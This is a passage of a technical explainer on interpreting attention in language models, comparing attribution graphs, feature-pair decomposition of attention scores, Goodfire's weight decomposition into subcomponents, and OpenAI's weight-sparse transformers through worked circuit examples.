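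Sparse autoencoders are available for full-size models such as Llama-3.1-8B, but they lose information. According to figures cited by the interpretability company Goodfire, inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into a single layer of GPT-4 raised the model's prediction error to the level it had reached after about 10% of its training compute. An explanation based on the features may therefore leave out part of what the model does.

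### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use learned features to trace a prediction through a whole model. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The nodes of a graph are the features active on one prompt, the token embeddings, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the features leave unexplained. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another.

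To make these effects add up, the method keeps every attention weight and normalisation divisor at its value from the original run. The effect of a source feature on a later one through a single head is then

$$a_{ij}\, f_s(j)\,\left(e_t \cdot W_{OV}\, d_s\right)$$

where $f_s(j)$ is the source feature's activation at position $j$ and $e_t$ is the target feature's encoder vector. The query-key product doesn't appear, because the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is fixed. A feature that makes the head attend to position $j$ gets no edge for doing so, however important it is. Yu and Ananiadou's score for query neurons has the same gap.

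Kamath and colleagues illustrate the problem using the "Aunt Sally" text described earlier, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name after a second "Aunt". The original graph has a strong edge from features for "Sally" at the earlier name to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that name. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the options but doesn't show how the model chose B.

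### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

To explain the attention itself, Kamath and colleagues write the stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiply out the score:

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

This extends the four-part split for a single neuron to every feature at once. Each term comes from one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position. If 50 features are active at each position, a single head has 2,500 terms, so the researchers list the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, showing which heads' scores are worth explaining.

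In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues weakened the features at "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. They did this only where the relevant heads computed their attention scores, leaving the heads' values unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is strong evidence that the features act through these heads' keys. To get this result, they had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

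Learned features seem to separate the roles quite well in this case. The "name of an aunt" features help the heads find the token, while the "Sally" features at the same token supply the name to copy. A neuron that contributed to both sets would be key-side and value-side at once. The experiment changed only the attention scores, so it doesn't show whether the aunt features also act through the values.

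Another prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), and the model answers "grand". Weakening "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "petit" instead. Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

In other cases, such as the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the same kind of feature acts on both the query and key sides. Matching the two positions requires some representation of aunts at each, so a better set of features is unlikely to remove this overlap.

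The method has been applied to a full-size commercial model, but only to selected prompts. It explains the scores before the softmax, so researchers must still inspect the other positions to see why they received less attention. Because it uses autoencoders trained on the residual stream instead of transcoders, effects through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, and an edge may describe only the prompt under study. In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features on the key side drew attention to the right option, but unexplained errors prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing where those features came from.

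Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional features that components write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. Another update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, in which each feature combines the attention patterns of several heads. These transcoders help when several heads perform one function together, but they take the original heads' attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the heads attend where they do.

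### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, writes each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of simple parts called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, r_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $r_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$, much like a neuron without the nonlinearity. The query, key, value and output matrices each have their own subcomponents, so a subcomponent of the key matrix is by definition only key-side. The roles of components that write to the residual stream remain ambiguous, because a feed-forward subcomponent's output can reach subcomponents of the query, key and value matrices.

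A matrix can be written as such a sum in many ways, and the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents for each token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the prediction. Training partly removes those estimated to be unimportant, both at random and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and penalizes any change in the model's output.

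Goodfire applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. In the second layer's attention block, 15 query, 48 key and 226 value subcomponents were in use. Most of the query and key subcomponents had weights in several heads, so a single head may not be the right unit for describing attention either.

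Written out, the sum over query-key pairs mentioned earlier is:

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (r_c \cdot x_i)\,\left(u_c^\top R_{\tau}\, u_{c'}\right)(r_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $c$ is a query subcomponent, $c'$ is a key subcomponent, and $R_\tau$ is the rotary encoding's rotation for a distance of $\tau$ tokens. The vectors $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the parts of their write directions that belong to this head. The middle factor is a complete dot product, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for queries and keys.

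Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens. It works with key subcomponent 329 to make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing 316 sharply reduced that attention in all the heads that showed this pattern. It also works with key subcomponent 119, which is active on punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Subcomponent 316 always acts on the query side, but where it directs attention depends on which keys are present.

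Query subcomponent 308 shows the same dependence more clearly. It activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems", including in phrases like "she is". But it usually affects the prediction only after words such as "it" or "there", which activate the key subcomponents that match it. A large activation therefore does not guarantee a query-side effect, even when the unit belongs to a single input. This part of the ambiguity comes from attention itself, because every attention score depends on two positions.

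The method can also trace information through a value input. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", a feed-forward subcomponent in the first layer is active at "princess" and contributes to a value subcomponent in the last layer. That value subcomponent helps carry the information to "lost", where the model predicts "her". Removing the output subcomponent on this route changed the top prediction to "his". The feed-forward subcomponent is active on female names but also on some scientific text, so decomposing the weights doesn't guarantee units with a single meaning.

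One advantage of the weight decomposition over transcoders is that the number of units needing a role label depends less on how many the researcher makes available. When Goodfire allowed a transcoder more features, the number it used grew almost in proportion, often because one broad feature split into several narrow ones. The weight decomposition used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether Goodfire halved the number available or quadrupled it. (This count uses a different threshold from the figure of 10,000.)

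But the decomposition doesn't fully reproduce the model. When Goodfire kept only the subcomponents marked as important, the prediction error was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had reached the higher error after 8% to 12% of its training compute. A stronger search for harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents also found some that broke the model, so some of those subcomponents must matter.

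The princess example shows that a small circuit can be misleading. Six subcomponents alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the 0.586 in the full model. But when Goodfire partly restored the other subcomponents in a harmful combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand such combinations had 150 subcomponents and still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 in this test. The six-part circuit contains the main route to the answer but leaves out the parts that keep other routes from interfering.

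Goodfire has not shown that the method works on a full-size model. The results for attention also come mostly from a few behaviors in one layer, so they don't show how cleanly the roles separate across the whole model.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary model, almost none of the weights are exactly zero, so a neuron affects a head's query, key and value. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights must be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can write to a coordinate of the residual stream that a head's key matrix reads but its value matrix does not.

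Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task.

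In the clearest example, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block are active at the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes, so it identifies the type.

A head in layer 10 reads the first neuron's output through its key and the second neuron's output through its value, so the first neuron is key-side and the second is value-side. The head's query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the last position, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit needs no query-side neuron that varies with the text.

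A small calculation shows how different the two roles are. Suppose the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 5, and nine other tokens have scores of 0. Suppose also that only the opening quote has a nonzero value, which is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote.

| | Attention to the opening quote | Head's output, double quote | Head's output, single quote |
|---|---|---|---|
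| Both neurons present | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| Detector removed | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Type neuron removed | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the detector weakens the signal, but its sign stays correct. Without the type neuron, the model attends as before but loses the information about which mark to use.

The two neurons and the head's two channels (one for the query and key, one for the value) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could give the same neurons additional roles on other text. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's components on their full training data and found that only some kept exactly the same meaning.

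### Several roles in a sparse model

In the same model family, one piece of information can also have several roles. In one task, the code sets a variable called `current` to either a set or a string, and the model later has to determine which. A head in layer 4 uses its value input to copy the embedding of `current` to the token that creates the set or string. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses its embedding in the query and the earlier copy in the key. The two match, so the head can retrieve the variable's type.

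The embedding of `current` is therefore value-side for the first head and both query-side and key-side for the second. The model finds the right token by comparing two copies of the same name, so the name has to enter both the query and the key. This overlap in roles isn't a side effect of superposition.

The role can also change between steps. In a task about nested lists, a head in layer 2 detects opening brackets through its value and averages the result over the text, which gives an estimate of how deeply the lists are nested. A head in layer 4 reads this estimate through its query. It attends mostly to a fixed default position unless the estimate is high enough, which turns a gradual signal into a yes-or-no decision.

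This description led to the correct prediction that the model would fail on long nested lists. The first head takes an average, so a very long list should dilute the signal from its brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar average but doesn't show that their neurons have equally separate roles.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats each weight as a unit and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. A single weight in a key matrix connects one coordinate of the stream to one coordinate of the key, so there is no doubt about which input it belongs to. Its contribution to a prediction can still vary between circuits.

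### The cost of sparsity and the link to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

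The quotation-mark circuit is unusually simple, even for a small model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for detailed study because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They tested the circuits by fixing everything else at its average, which is less demanding than Goodfire's search for harmful combinations. They acknowledge that full confidence requires a stricter test.

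To connect their results with existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one. Learned maps called bridges translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In the four-layer sparse model, they changed the coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single. Translating this change into the ordinary model made it much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

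The bridge experiment shows that the ordinary model also represents the type of quotation mark in a direction that affects its answer. It doesn't show that the ordinary model separates the key-side and value-side roles, because the translated change was added to the residual stream, where it could reach the query, key and value inputs of the next layer's heads. Testing for that separation would require path patching.
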